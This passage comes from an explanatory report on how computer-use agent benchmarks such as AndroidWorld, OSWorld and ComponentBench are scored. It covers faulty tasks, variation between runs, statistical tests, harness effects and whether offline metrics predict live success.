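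Leaving the tasks out can also change how agents compare. K²-Agent ties with Wang and colleagues' agent on the full benchmark but leads it by about two points when those tasks are removed.

Some random seeds can produce an AndroidWorld task that asks the agent to delete every recipe with an ingredient, such as black garlic, that no recipe in the app contains. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld's set-up code reduces the risk of such combinations, but that no automated check confirms in advance that each task is possible under every random setting.

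Resets don't always return the phone to the same state, either. Lim and colleagues replayed the actions from 80 recorded attempts, beginning at the start of each task. Fifteen replays ended in a different state, mainly because of traces left by earlier tasks. For example, if a menu lists recently used apps first, its order depends on which tasks ran earlier, so the same tap can open a different app.

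*ColorAgent* (2025) reports a similar problem with the camera, which could start in photo or video mode depending on the previous task. The fix was to reset six apps before any task that used them, though the paper concedes that a good agent should cope with either mode. Resetting makes the test more consistent but less realistic, because a user's phone doesn't reset itself between requests.

Lim and colleagues found that the emulator can take a screenshot in the middle of an animation, so the agent sees a screen that is about to change. Some checkers depend on the phone's clock, so a slow attempt could get a different verdict from a fast one. The researchers left four tasks out of part of their study because they couldn't run or score them reliably.

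Many researchers run the emulator inside Docker, a program that packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. AndroidWorld's Docker version is experimental and hasn't been extensively tested, according to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Lim and colleagues ran 18 models with and without Docker, and 12 completed fewer tasks in Docker. The largest drop was from 56 tasks to 27, for a Qwen3-VL model. Ordinary variation between runs may explain the small differences but probably not that one.

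Users have reported other problems on AndroidWorld's public issue list. One entry in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / google-research/android_world issues and pull requests* describes a model that failed to tap "Allow" when the Contacts app asked for permission to send notifications. Real phones often show such prompts, so handling one could be a fair test of the agent. But if the set-up code should have dealt with the prompt beforehand, its appearance is a fault in the task.

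AndroidWorld fixes the version of Android and of every app, so it has largely avoided the problems that changing apps and websites cause in OSWorld. But this also makes the test less like current phones each year. Favreau and colleagues tested on newer systems, with Android 14 on their cloud emulators and Android 17 on physical phones. The cloud emulators couldn't support text messages or the camera, so they ran those tasks on the standard emulator. Their 98.0% therefore combines results from three environments and isn't strictly a score on the original one.

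### What the remedies cost

The surest way to keep a benchmark's websites from changing is to run copies of them, as WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 do. Copies don't block the agent, and the tester can reset them. But they take a lot of work to build, so a benchmark can include only a few, and they leave out the CAPTCHAs and redesigns that agents face on the real web.

Using frozen copies of websites also does not improve the checkers. In Qian's audit, WebArena and AssistantBench both had a wrong-verdict rate of 21.7%. The errors in AssistantBench all came from broken tasks on the live web, while those in WebArena all came from checkers that rejected valid work on frozen sites.

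An easier option is to drop the tasks that need the internet, as Aggarwal and colleagues did for their speed tests and OpenAI did for its OSWorld 2.0 score. This makes the results easier to repeat but less useful to someone who wants an agent to book travel or compare prices.

XLANG Lab can test agents centrally on up to 50 cloud machines at once, which cuts a test from more than ten hours to minutes. Every agent gets the same tasks under the same conditions, so developers can't quietly edit a task to suit their own agent. However, they have to share their agent with the team, and central testing doesn't fix faulty checkers. The WebArena results show that a faulty checker can favour one model over another even when it scores both.

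Repairs improve the test but make it harder to compare scores over time. If XLANG Lab fixes a task that no agent could pass, later agents score higher without being any better. Epoch AI criticises the continual edits to OSWorld for this reason. It also notes that people still call the repaired version "OSWorld", so a reader may not know which tasks a score refers to. Xue and colleagues plan to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, but they can only estimate how hard a new task will be.

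Qian recommends assigning version numbers to the tasks, environment and checkers, and updating all three together. Readers could then see when two scores come from different versions, but not how much of the gap is due to the change. Measuring that requires running the same agents on both versions. If an unchanged agent scores 70% on the old version and 74% on the new one, the repairs raised its score by about four points. Such reruns are expensive for long tasks, and they are possible only while the older models are still available.

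## How much scores move between runs and between settings

Running an unchanged agent on the original and repaired versions of a benchmark shows the effect of the repairs only if the agent performs about the same from run to run on the same version. Many agents pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and their scores can change far more when a tester gives them extra steps or a different view of the screen.

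### Passing once and passing every time

For MiniWoB++, pass@*k* was the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The stricter pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

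Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds twice. Of the six possible pairs of runs, one contains two successes and one contains two failures. Therefore pass^2, the share of pairs in which both runs succeed, is 1/6, and pass@2, the share in which at least one run succeeds, is 5/6.

| Task | Successes in 4 runs | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an event | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Merge two notes | 2 | 83% | 17% |
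| Save a map track | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | 50% | 61% | 39% |

A high pass@*k* helps a user who can check the results and discard failures, but a user who leaves an agent to file the same report every Friday needs a high pass^*k*.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so its result varied between runs on about 42% of the tasks.

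The same agent averaged 57.6% over three runs. If it had a 57.6% chance of passing every task, it would have passed fewer than one task in 200 ten times in a row. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it could do reliably, though there was also a large group of tasks it passed only some of the time. That group seems to be much smaller for newer models. In the five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks, only two tasks had mixed results.

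### Why an agent passes and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. They ran each setting three times and compared pass^3.

Language models normally pick each word partly at random. The researchers removed this randomness from three small models by setting the temperature to zero and preventing the slight numerical differences that arise when a server handles several requests together. In another test, they also had each model write a plan once and reuse it on every run.

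| Model | Normal | No random sampling | No random sampling, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Without random sampling, two models became more reliable and one became less so, but none became fully consistent. OpenCUA, for example, passed 25.9% of its attempts on average but only 18.0% of tasks on all three attempts. The remaining differences between runs probably came from the computer, such as how quickly a window loaded.

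Small changes to the desktop also lowered some scores. When the researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which wasn't statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. The researchers treat all five changes as cosmetic, but a new time zone could change the right answer to a request about "tomorrow".

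Ambiguous instructions made more difference. One task's instruction is "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for all future ones. Another asks for a "note" on a slide, and Kimi K2.5 added a comment when the checker required speaker notes. An agent that interprets an instruction in different reasonable ways from run to run will pass only some of the time.

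The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite every instruction to include whatever the checker required. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, 20 because the new wording made the task impossible and five because it gave away the answer. In separate tests, they let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. Before each retry, it learned either only that it had failed, or what was wrong, from an AI model playing the user.

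| pass^3 | Original | Rewritten instruction | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Some of these gains come from working around faulty checkers. One user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the checker passes only documents that list exactly three. Rewriting the instruction to specify three raises the agent's successes from zero to three in three runs, but would leave a user who wanted five addresses worse off.

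To test the effect of planning, the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same task and turned the lessons into a plan for the next runs. Over two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi K2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that the model comparing the runs gave Claude incomplete advice because Claude often used code, whose effects don't always appear in screenshots. The plans came from attempts at the same tasks used in the test, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks.

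### Equal scores and untidy passes

A benchmark score can stay the same between runs while many of the individual task results change. For *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 2,910 short web tasks, each centred on one kind of control, such as a slider or a date picker. They repeated some of their tests on 278 of the tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% on both runs, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

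Across eight combinations of model and harness, the share of tasks that changed outcome ranged from 2.5% to 17.3%, while total scores differed by at most 1.4 points. So a developer who wants to know whether an agent can operate a particular slider needs to run that task several times, even if the overall score looks stable.

A successful attempt can also include detours or loops. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced GraceBench, which has 169 tasks in ten apps on physical Android phones. They mapped each app's screens and the actions that connect them, then compared video of every attempt with the routes to the goal. Of 1,294 successful attempts, 663 (51.24%) left those routes at some point or got stuck in a loop.

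GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%. With detailed instructions, however, it recovered from only 56% of its departures, the lowest share of the eleven models. It departed less often than most, so the departures it did make may have been harder to recover from.

AI models labelled the steps, and humans checked a 10% sample. A valid route could count as a departure if it was missing from the map. Zhang and colleagues also ran each combination of model, task and instruction only once. An agent that wanders before succeeding is plausibly more likely to fail next time, but the GraceBench results can't confirm this.

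### How precise a score is

If an agent passes a share *p* of *N* tasks, the usual standard error and 95% interval are

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

A score of 70% on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points. For a score of 85% on 361 OSWorld tasks, the interval is about ±4 points. These are ranges for how the agent would score on other tasks of the same kind, assuming the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of them.

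Someone who only wants to know how the agent would do on a second run of the same tasks needs a smaller figure. Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task *i*, and *p* the average of these chances. Then

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

The average term on the right measures variation between runs, and the variance term measures variation in difficulty between tasks. An agent that passes the same 70% of tasks on every run and always fails the rest has no variation between runs, but it would still get a different score on a new set of tasks.

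ComponentBench's repeated runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs compared with how much they vary with the choice of tasks. If a model succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two runs of that task disagree with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). GPT-5 mini's disagreement rate of 17.3% therefore implies an average variance between runs, *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), of about 0.087, which is about a third of the total variance of 0.525 × 0.475 ≈ 0.249. The standard error of its score is 1.8 points for a rerun of the same tasks and 3.0 points when the choice of tasks is included. Averaging ten runs would reduce the first to 0.6 points but the second only to about 2.5, because more runs don't add more tasks.

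The seven-point spread in M3A's scores across three AndroidWorld seeds combines variation between runs with variation in task details, because a new seed changes both.

The largest study of repeated runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), used coding agents, which work with files and commands. Each set-up was run ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a model's output. Attempts often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies. Each step a computer-use agent takes also depends on earlier ones, so small early differences could grow in the same way.

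Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported gain of two or three points from a single run may be noise. They recommend deciding in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement.

The simple interval can also be too narrow because tasks in the same app share menus and controls, so an agent that can't use one of them may fail several tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* accounts for this by resampling. Within each app, a program repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, then does the same for starting conditions and then for runs, and recalculates the score each time. In simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 95% of the time. Intervals made by redrawing only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time.

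### Testing a claimed improvement

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for agents that plan the right action but then perform a different one. Of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, an agent trained with PACT completed 80, one trained without the part of the method that protects correct plans completed 73, and one trained in the ordinary way completed 70.

The difference between 80 and 73 tasks is 6.0 points. If the two sets of results were independent, its standard error would be

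√(0.690 × 0.310/116 + 0.629 × 0.371/116) = 6.2 points

The gap is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The 8.6-point gap over ordinary training is about 1.4 standard errors, which is still weak evidence.

But the results aren't independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. A paired test takes this into account and can detect smaller improvements. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used to compare their settings, counts the tasks that only the new agent passes (*b*) and those that only the old one passes (*c*):

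χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For 80 against 73, *b* − *c* is 7. If PACT gained nine tasks and lost two, χ² is 4.5, which is significant. If it gained ten and lost three, χ² is 3.8, which is just below the threshold. An exact version of the test suits such small numbers better, and with it the result is significant only if PACT lost at most one task.

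If these agents varied as much as the ones in ComponentBench, between 3 and 20 of the 116 tasks would change outcome when the same agent ran again, so this few losses would be unusual. Cai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which might reduce the variation, but other studies found that this doesn't reliably remove it.

A paired test needs both agents' results on every task, with the same random details for both. Several runs per agent would be even better, because the tester could then compare how often each agent passes each task. The comparison would still apply only to these particular trained agents, so researchers would have to repeat the training to show that the training method itself is better.

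Results on OSWorld provide some further support for PACT. Separately trained desktop versions of the three methods completed 163, 157 and 151 of 369 tasks. These gaps are also small, but the methods finish in the same order on both benchmarks.

### A script that never looks at the screen

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also questions what a high score on a fixed benchmark means. Its researchers, at Meta, recorded a strong model's successful attempts and wrote a script that replayed the clicks and keystrokes without seeing the screen. They recorded Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and on DigiWorld, their own benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro on 96 of MobileWorld's tasks.

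| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Blind script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The script works on OSWorld and MobileWorld because each task always begins in the same state. If the environment also responds the same way every time, a script that stores one success from *k* attempts at a task will pass that task whenever at least one of the attempts passed. Its expected score therefore equals the original model's pass@*k*.

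The script's result means that a model trained on recordings of these tasks could score well while barely reading the screen. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 relied on memory, because the script had to get its solutions from a capable model.

The researchers propose five criteria for a good benchmark and rate ten existing ones, including the three main benchmarks here:

| Criterion | MiniWoB++ | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
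|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks the environment's internal state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The apps are realistic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software confirms in advance that every version of a task is possible and not already done | No | Partly | Partly |
| The environment is self-contained and resets fully | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several features vary independently, such as data and appearance | Partly | Partly | No |

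Rating OSWorld as self-contained is too generous, since some of its tasks use live websites. The criteria also don't cover whether a checker scores tasks correctly.

DigiWorld, the only benchmark that the researchers rate as meeting all five criteria, has 15 purpose-built Android apps. It varies the details of the request, the data in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen, giving over 3.2 million combinations. Changing only the theme raised or lowered Claude's success rate by an average of 16 points. Some of that is chance, because the average ignores the direction of each change and so random rises and falls don't cancel out. But it suggests that a score from one theme can be a poor guide to the score from another.

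The same researchers object to pass@*k* as the main score for computer use. A programmer can generate several versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works, but an agent's failed attempts can have lasting effects.

### Steps, screen tools and retries

The step budget can affect scores more than variation between runs does. When XLANG Lab tested models on OSWorld-Verified with different step budgets, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0%.

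The budget can also decide which model comes first. Guan and colleagues recorded how many steps each agent took and compared this with a person's steps on the same task. These are the shares of ComponentBench tasks that models working from screenshots alone completed within different multiples of the human number:

| Model | Human steps | Twice | Five times | Full 20-step budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
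| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.0% | 77.8% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.2% | 68.9% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 28.2% | 38.7% | 48.9% |

GPT-5.4 mini scores 12 points higher than GPT-5.4 at the number of steps a human takes, but almost seven points lower at the full 20 steps. All the figures come from attempts with a 20-step limit, so an agent told it had fewer steps might have acted differently.

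Harnesses can also count steps differently. Of the two that Guan and colleagues tested, Browser-Use lets a model take up to four actions per step, so its 20-step budget allows up to 80 actions, compared with 20 in the other harness.

The way a model sees and controls the page can have an even larger effect. Guan and colleagues tested the same models in four set-ups, all of which included a screenshot. Browser-Use added information from the page's code, and the accessibility tree set-up added a list of elements to choose from. The third set-up drew numbered labels on the screenshot. The fourth provided only the screenshot and required the model to give coordinates.

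| Set-up | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 95.2% | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| Accessibility tree | 89.6% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| Numbered labels | 87.1% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| Screenshot only | 85.4% | 83.8% | 48.9% |

GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with the accessibility tree but 35 points lower with screenshots alone. GPT-5.4 does better without the tree or the labels, possibly because they clutter its input. Extra tools also don't help with every task. On drag-and-drop tasks, six models averaged 29.7% with Browser-Use and 57.4% with screenshots alone, because Browser-Use's commands can't fully reproduce a mouse drag.

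Guan and colleagues ran the GPT models through OpenAI's general interface instead of its computer-use tools, which they warn may have lowered the scores. The results are good evidence that the harness matters, but they don't show how well each model performs in the set-up its developer intended.

Limits on text have received less attention. Cai and colleagues limited each response from their mobile agents to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the model at most ten earlier steps. A model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before naming an action, and a model working on a long task could lose information it needs later. All the agents had the same limits, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how the limits affected scores.

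Retries can change a ranking as well. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 averaged 50.8% with one attempt and 62.3% when it could try again after learning that it had failed. With feedback on what was wrong, it reached 72.7%, above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 70.2% with a single attempt. Both kinds of retry relied on the benchmark's checker to detect failure, so outside a benchmark they have the same limits as retries on MiniWoB++.

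## Studies that score the same models offline and online

Live tests need a running phone or desktop, and their scores vary from run to run. If matching recorded steps ranked models the same way, researchers could do most of their testing offline. Several studies have checked this by scoring the same models both ways. They found that offline scores usually separate strong models from weak ones but can be badly wrong about particular models, and that a model can get better at matching recordings without getting better at live tasks.

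In an early comparison in 2024, SeeAct's developers tested the web agent, which Rawles and colleagues adapted for Android, on Mind2Web's recordings and on live websites. It completed more tasks on the live websites, partly because the recordings didn't allow for alternative routes. Later studies have examined whether offline scores at least rank models correctly.

### A test that keeps the model's own history

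Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, proposed a compromise between the two kinds of test, called Semi-Online Performance (SOP). It uses recordings from AndroidControl's test set and gives the model only the high-level instruction. Each task goes as follows:

1. The model sees the first recorded screen, writes out its reasoning and proposes an action.
2. If the action matches the recorded one, the harness adds the model's own reasoning and action to the history and shows the next recorded screen.
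3. If the action doesn't match, the task ends there.

The SOP score is the average of progress and task success, both calculated as in an ordinary offline test. A model that matches three of five steps in one task and every step in another has a progress of 80%, a task success of 50% and an SOP score of 65%.

Keeping the model's reasoning matters because it may contain information that the agent needs later. For example, one AndroidWorld task asks the agent to copy transactions from a picture of a receipt into a new file. A model that Lu and colleagues trained with an ordinary offline method planned to open the next app but marked the task as finished instead. Their final model, UI-S1-7B, kept track of the transactions over 12 steps and saved them correctly.

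To see how well SOP predicts live results, Lu and colleagues fitted a straight line to models' scores on SOP and AndroidWorld, and did the same for two ordinary offline tests. They measured the fit with

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a model's AndroidWorld score, *ŷ* is the score the line predicts, and *ȳ* is the average score. An R² of 1 means that the line predicts every score exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time.

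| Test on recordings | R² with AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| SOP | 0.934 |
| AndroidControl, high-level instructions | 0.470 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 0.398 |

### How much the close fit proves

The correlation is weaker in the paper's main results, which list both an SOP score and an AndroidWorld score for 11 entries. A line fitted to these has an R² of only 0.57, though the published fit may have used a different selection of models. Nine of the entries also have an AndroidControl score, so SOP can be compared directly with ordinary step accuracy. On those nine, R² is 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for step accuracy, a gap less than half as large as in the published figures.

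SOP can distinguish models that have similar step-matching scores but different online scores. AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of AndroidControl steps and UI-S1-7B matched 68.2%, but they scored 16.4% and 34.0% on AndroidWorld. Their SOP progress scores were 17.1% and 32.4%.

It is less clear that SOP is more accurate because it uses the model's own history. The two scores are also calculated differently. SOP measures how far a model gets before a mismatch, while the AndroidControl figure is the share of all steps matched. And an SOP task ends at the first mismatch, so every action in the history matches the person's. The model's own history therefore differs from the recorded one mainly in its reasoning.

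A rough calculation suggests that this reasoning does matter. If a model matches each step with probability *p* and every task has five steps, its expected progress is

(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵) / 5

This calculation gives 38% for AgentCPM and 37% for UI-S1, based on their AndroidControl scores. UI-S1's actual progress was close to its calculated figure, but AgentCPM's was less than half, so AgentCPM seems to do much worse when it has to work from its own history. The calculation treats all steps as equally hard, and the two AndroidControl scores may come from different set-ups.

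Models with similar SOP scores can also perform very differently online. The untrained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 13.0% and 14.0% on SOP, but 14.9% and 28.3% on AndroidWorld.

### Training that raises one score and lowers another

Lu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in several ways. Supervised training taught it to imitate recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching individual steps, with the person's recorded actions as its history. Semi-online reinforcement learning, the paper's new method, kept the model's own history and gave each action some credit for later matches.

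| Training | AndroidControl steps | GUI-Odyssey steps | SOP score | AndroidWorld | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 52.4% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 54.0% |
| Supervised | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.2% | 21.7% | 46.7% |
| Offline reinforcement | 59.0% | 48.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% | 53.3% |
| Semi-online reinforcement | 66.8% | 56.3% | 23.3% | 30.4% | 57.6% |
| Supervised, then semi-online (UI-S1-7B) | 68.2% | 59.5% | 24.4% | 34.0% | 60.9% |

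Supervised training raised the AndroidWorld score by 6.8 points but lowered the MiniWoB++ score by 7.3, possibly because the training recordings came from Android apps, which resemble AndroidWorld more than MiniWoB++'s artificial pages. But the changes amount to about eight AndroidWorld tasks and seven MiniWoB++ tasks, so either could be noise. The paper includes a prompt for GPT-4o to judge MiniWoB++ attempts, so those scores may not come from the pages' own checkers.

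The prompt may affect the score as much as supervised training does. The table's 14.9% for the untrained model was measured with the researchers' own prompt. Elsewhere in the same results, the untrained model scores 22.0% without that prompt, slightly above the score after supervised training.

Offline reinforcement learning raised AndroidControl accuracy by 6.3 points but the AndroidWorld score by only 0.8, or about one task. Supervised training raised AndroidControl accuracy less and the AndroidWorld score much more. A developer choosing between the two by AndroidControl accuracy or SOP would have picked offline reinforcement learning, which did worse on AndroidWorld.

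In another experiment, the researchers changed semi-online training so that whenever the model made a mistake, the harness supplied the recorded action along with reasoning written by a different model. With 1,000 training samples, allowing unlimited corrections hardly changed the SOP score (22.6%, compared with 22.3% without corrections) but lowered the live AndroidWorld score from 30.0% to 24.0%.

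### A related metric with a weaker fit

A 2026 study led by the phone maker Xiaomi, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, tested a similar metric called SOEval. SOEval also adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history after a match. After a mismatch, however, it adds the person's action and continues to the end of the recording. Its main score is the share of all steps matched, averaged over five collections of Android recordings.

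In the calendar example, Model A taps "+" first, which is a valid route, and Model B taps the wrong date. Both then match the other four steps. SOP stops scoring both at the first screen and gives them a progress of zero, while SOEval gives them 80%. SOEval gets more information from each recording because it uses the later steps. But neither metric distinguishes Model A, which would have succeeded live, from Model B, which would probably have failed.

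The Xiaomi-led study compared six models' AndroidWorld results with their SOEval scores and ordinary offline accuracy. The numbers in brackets are ranks, where 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | AndroidWorld | SOEval step accuracy | Offline step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 13.0% (1) | 55.93% (1) | 56.68% (2) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% (2) | 62.84% (3) | 60.39% (3) |
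| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0% (3) | 57.66% (2) | 54.52% (1) |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9% (4) | 76.16% (6) | 74.09% (6) |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% (5) | 67.37% (4) | 65.49% (4) |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0% (6) | 71.66% (5) | 70.95% (5) |

R² with AndroidWorld was 0.62 for SOEval and 0.48 for offline accuracy. The study also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

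ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The SOEval ranks differ from the AndroidWorld ranks by 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. For offline accuracy, the squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66.

The whole difference between 0.77 and 0.66 comes from one pair of models. Offline accuracy ranks Qwen2.5-VL-3B above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, even though Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking scored four times as high on AndroidWorld. SOEval ranks the two correctly, but by less than two points.

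Six models are too few to show which metric is better. Of the 720 ways to order them, 37 (5%) would give a correlation of at least 0.77 with the AndroidWorld order, and 63 (9%) would give at least 0.66. The top three models are only 1.1 points apart on AndroidWorld, well within the usual noise in live scores. If UI-Venus had completed two more tasks, it would have come first, and the correlations would have been 0.94 and 0.83.

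R² depends heavily on the weakest model. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it is 0.65 for SOEval and 0.67 for ordinary offline accuracy, which reverses their order.

There is better evidence that a model's own history affects its choices. The researchers gave GUI-Owl-7B histories that mixed its own earlier reasoning and actions with the recorded ones. The more of its own history the model received, the more steps it matched, and its most recent steps helped most. This supports the idea behind both metrics, but it doesn't show that either predicts live success. The researchers describe SOEval as an approximation, not a substitute for live testing.

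SOEval's R² of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.934 published for SOP, but the two studies used different models and recordings, so the difference doesn't show that SOP is the better metric.

### Accepting several actions on a desktop

SOP and SOEval accept only the recorded action at each step, but AgentNetBench, from *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also accepts other valid actions, which the researchers added after reviewing each task by hand. This offline test has 100 tasks recorded on Windows and macOS. A click must land inside the box around an accepted target, and typed text must be close enough to the expected text. The model must also declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

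Wang and colleagues compared AgentNetBench with success on OSWorld-Verified under a 15-step budget. They report a clear positive relationship that follows a power law. Five models have published scores on both:

| Model | AgentNetBench step accuracy | OSWorld-Verified, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
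| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, except that OpenAI's agent and OpenCUA-7B swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.9. But the general-purpose Qwen models complete less than 5% of the OSWorld tasks, while the specialised agents complete at least 24%. Any test that separates these two groups will have a high correlation with OSWorld, even if it can't rank the models within each group.

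The OpenCUA models were also trained on other recordings from the collection that AgentNetBench draws on, which gave them an advantage offline and may be why OpenCUA-7B outscored OpenAI's agent there. Another possible reason is that step accuracy gives little weight to stopping, which is only one step in each task. OpenAI's agent ended 80.0% of tasks at the right step, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. In a live attempt, an agent that stops too early can fail the whole task.

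Small differences in step accuracy can also correspond to large differences in live success. OpenAI's agent was 6.1 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on AgentNetBench but completed almost six times as many OSWorld tasks. This is consistent with errors compounding over a task, as in the formula *p*ⁿ. A developer who dismisses an offline gain of a few points could therefore overlook a large improvement in live success.

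The researchers expected the best agreement under a low step budget, because an agent then has little time to recover from its mistakes. But these five models finished in the same order with 100 steps as with 15. The larger budget added less than six points to any model's score, so the models may not have been good enough at recovering from mistakes for the extra steps to change the ranking.

### Models that do better live

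*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on popular Chinese phone apps, both offline and live. The offline test had 109 tasks averaging five steps each, and an agent passed a task only if it matched every step. In the live test, agents could take any route.

| Model | Steps matched offline | Tasks passed offline | Tasks passed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
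| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

If *p* is the step score, *p*⁵ predicts task scores of 28%, 39% and 42%. The offline task scores are close to these predictions, and the live scores are all higher. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to agents being able to go back after opening the wrong page in a live app.

Recovery probably helped, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Zeng and colleagues used only 86 of the 109 tasks live, dropping those that ran into problems such as failed logins. UI-TARS passed about 32 tasks offline. If all of these were among the 86, its offline score on those 86 tasks would be about 37%, close to its live score of 38.9%.

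GPT-4o judged the live attempts, and Lù and colleagues found it too lenient when judging web agents. The UItron models also had extra reinforcement learning before the live test, so of the three models, only UI-TARS was the same in both tests. The size of the gap between offline and live scores is therefore uncertain, but the models rank in the same order on both.

### Better imitation without better results

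*Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, provides the clearest example of offline and online scores diverging during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate successful attempts by larger language models. During training, they measured the probability the model assigned to the larger models' responses and also tested it live on WorkArena's office tasks and on MiniWoB.

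This likelihood measure differs from step accuracy because a model can assign the right action a fairly high probability and still choose another. But both measure how well a model imitates a successful attempt when given that attempt's earlier steps instead of its own.

The researchers trained several versions of the model with different learning rates, which set how much a model changes after each batch of examples. On new variants of familiar WorkArena tasks, the version that was worst at predicting the larger models' responses completed the most tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, all the versions predicted those responses about equally well, but one had lost almost all ability to complete tasks on either benchmark.

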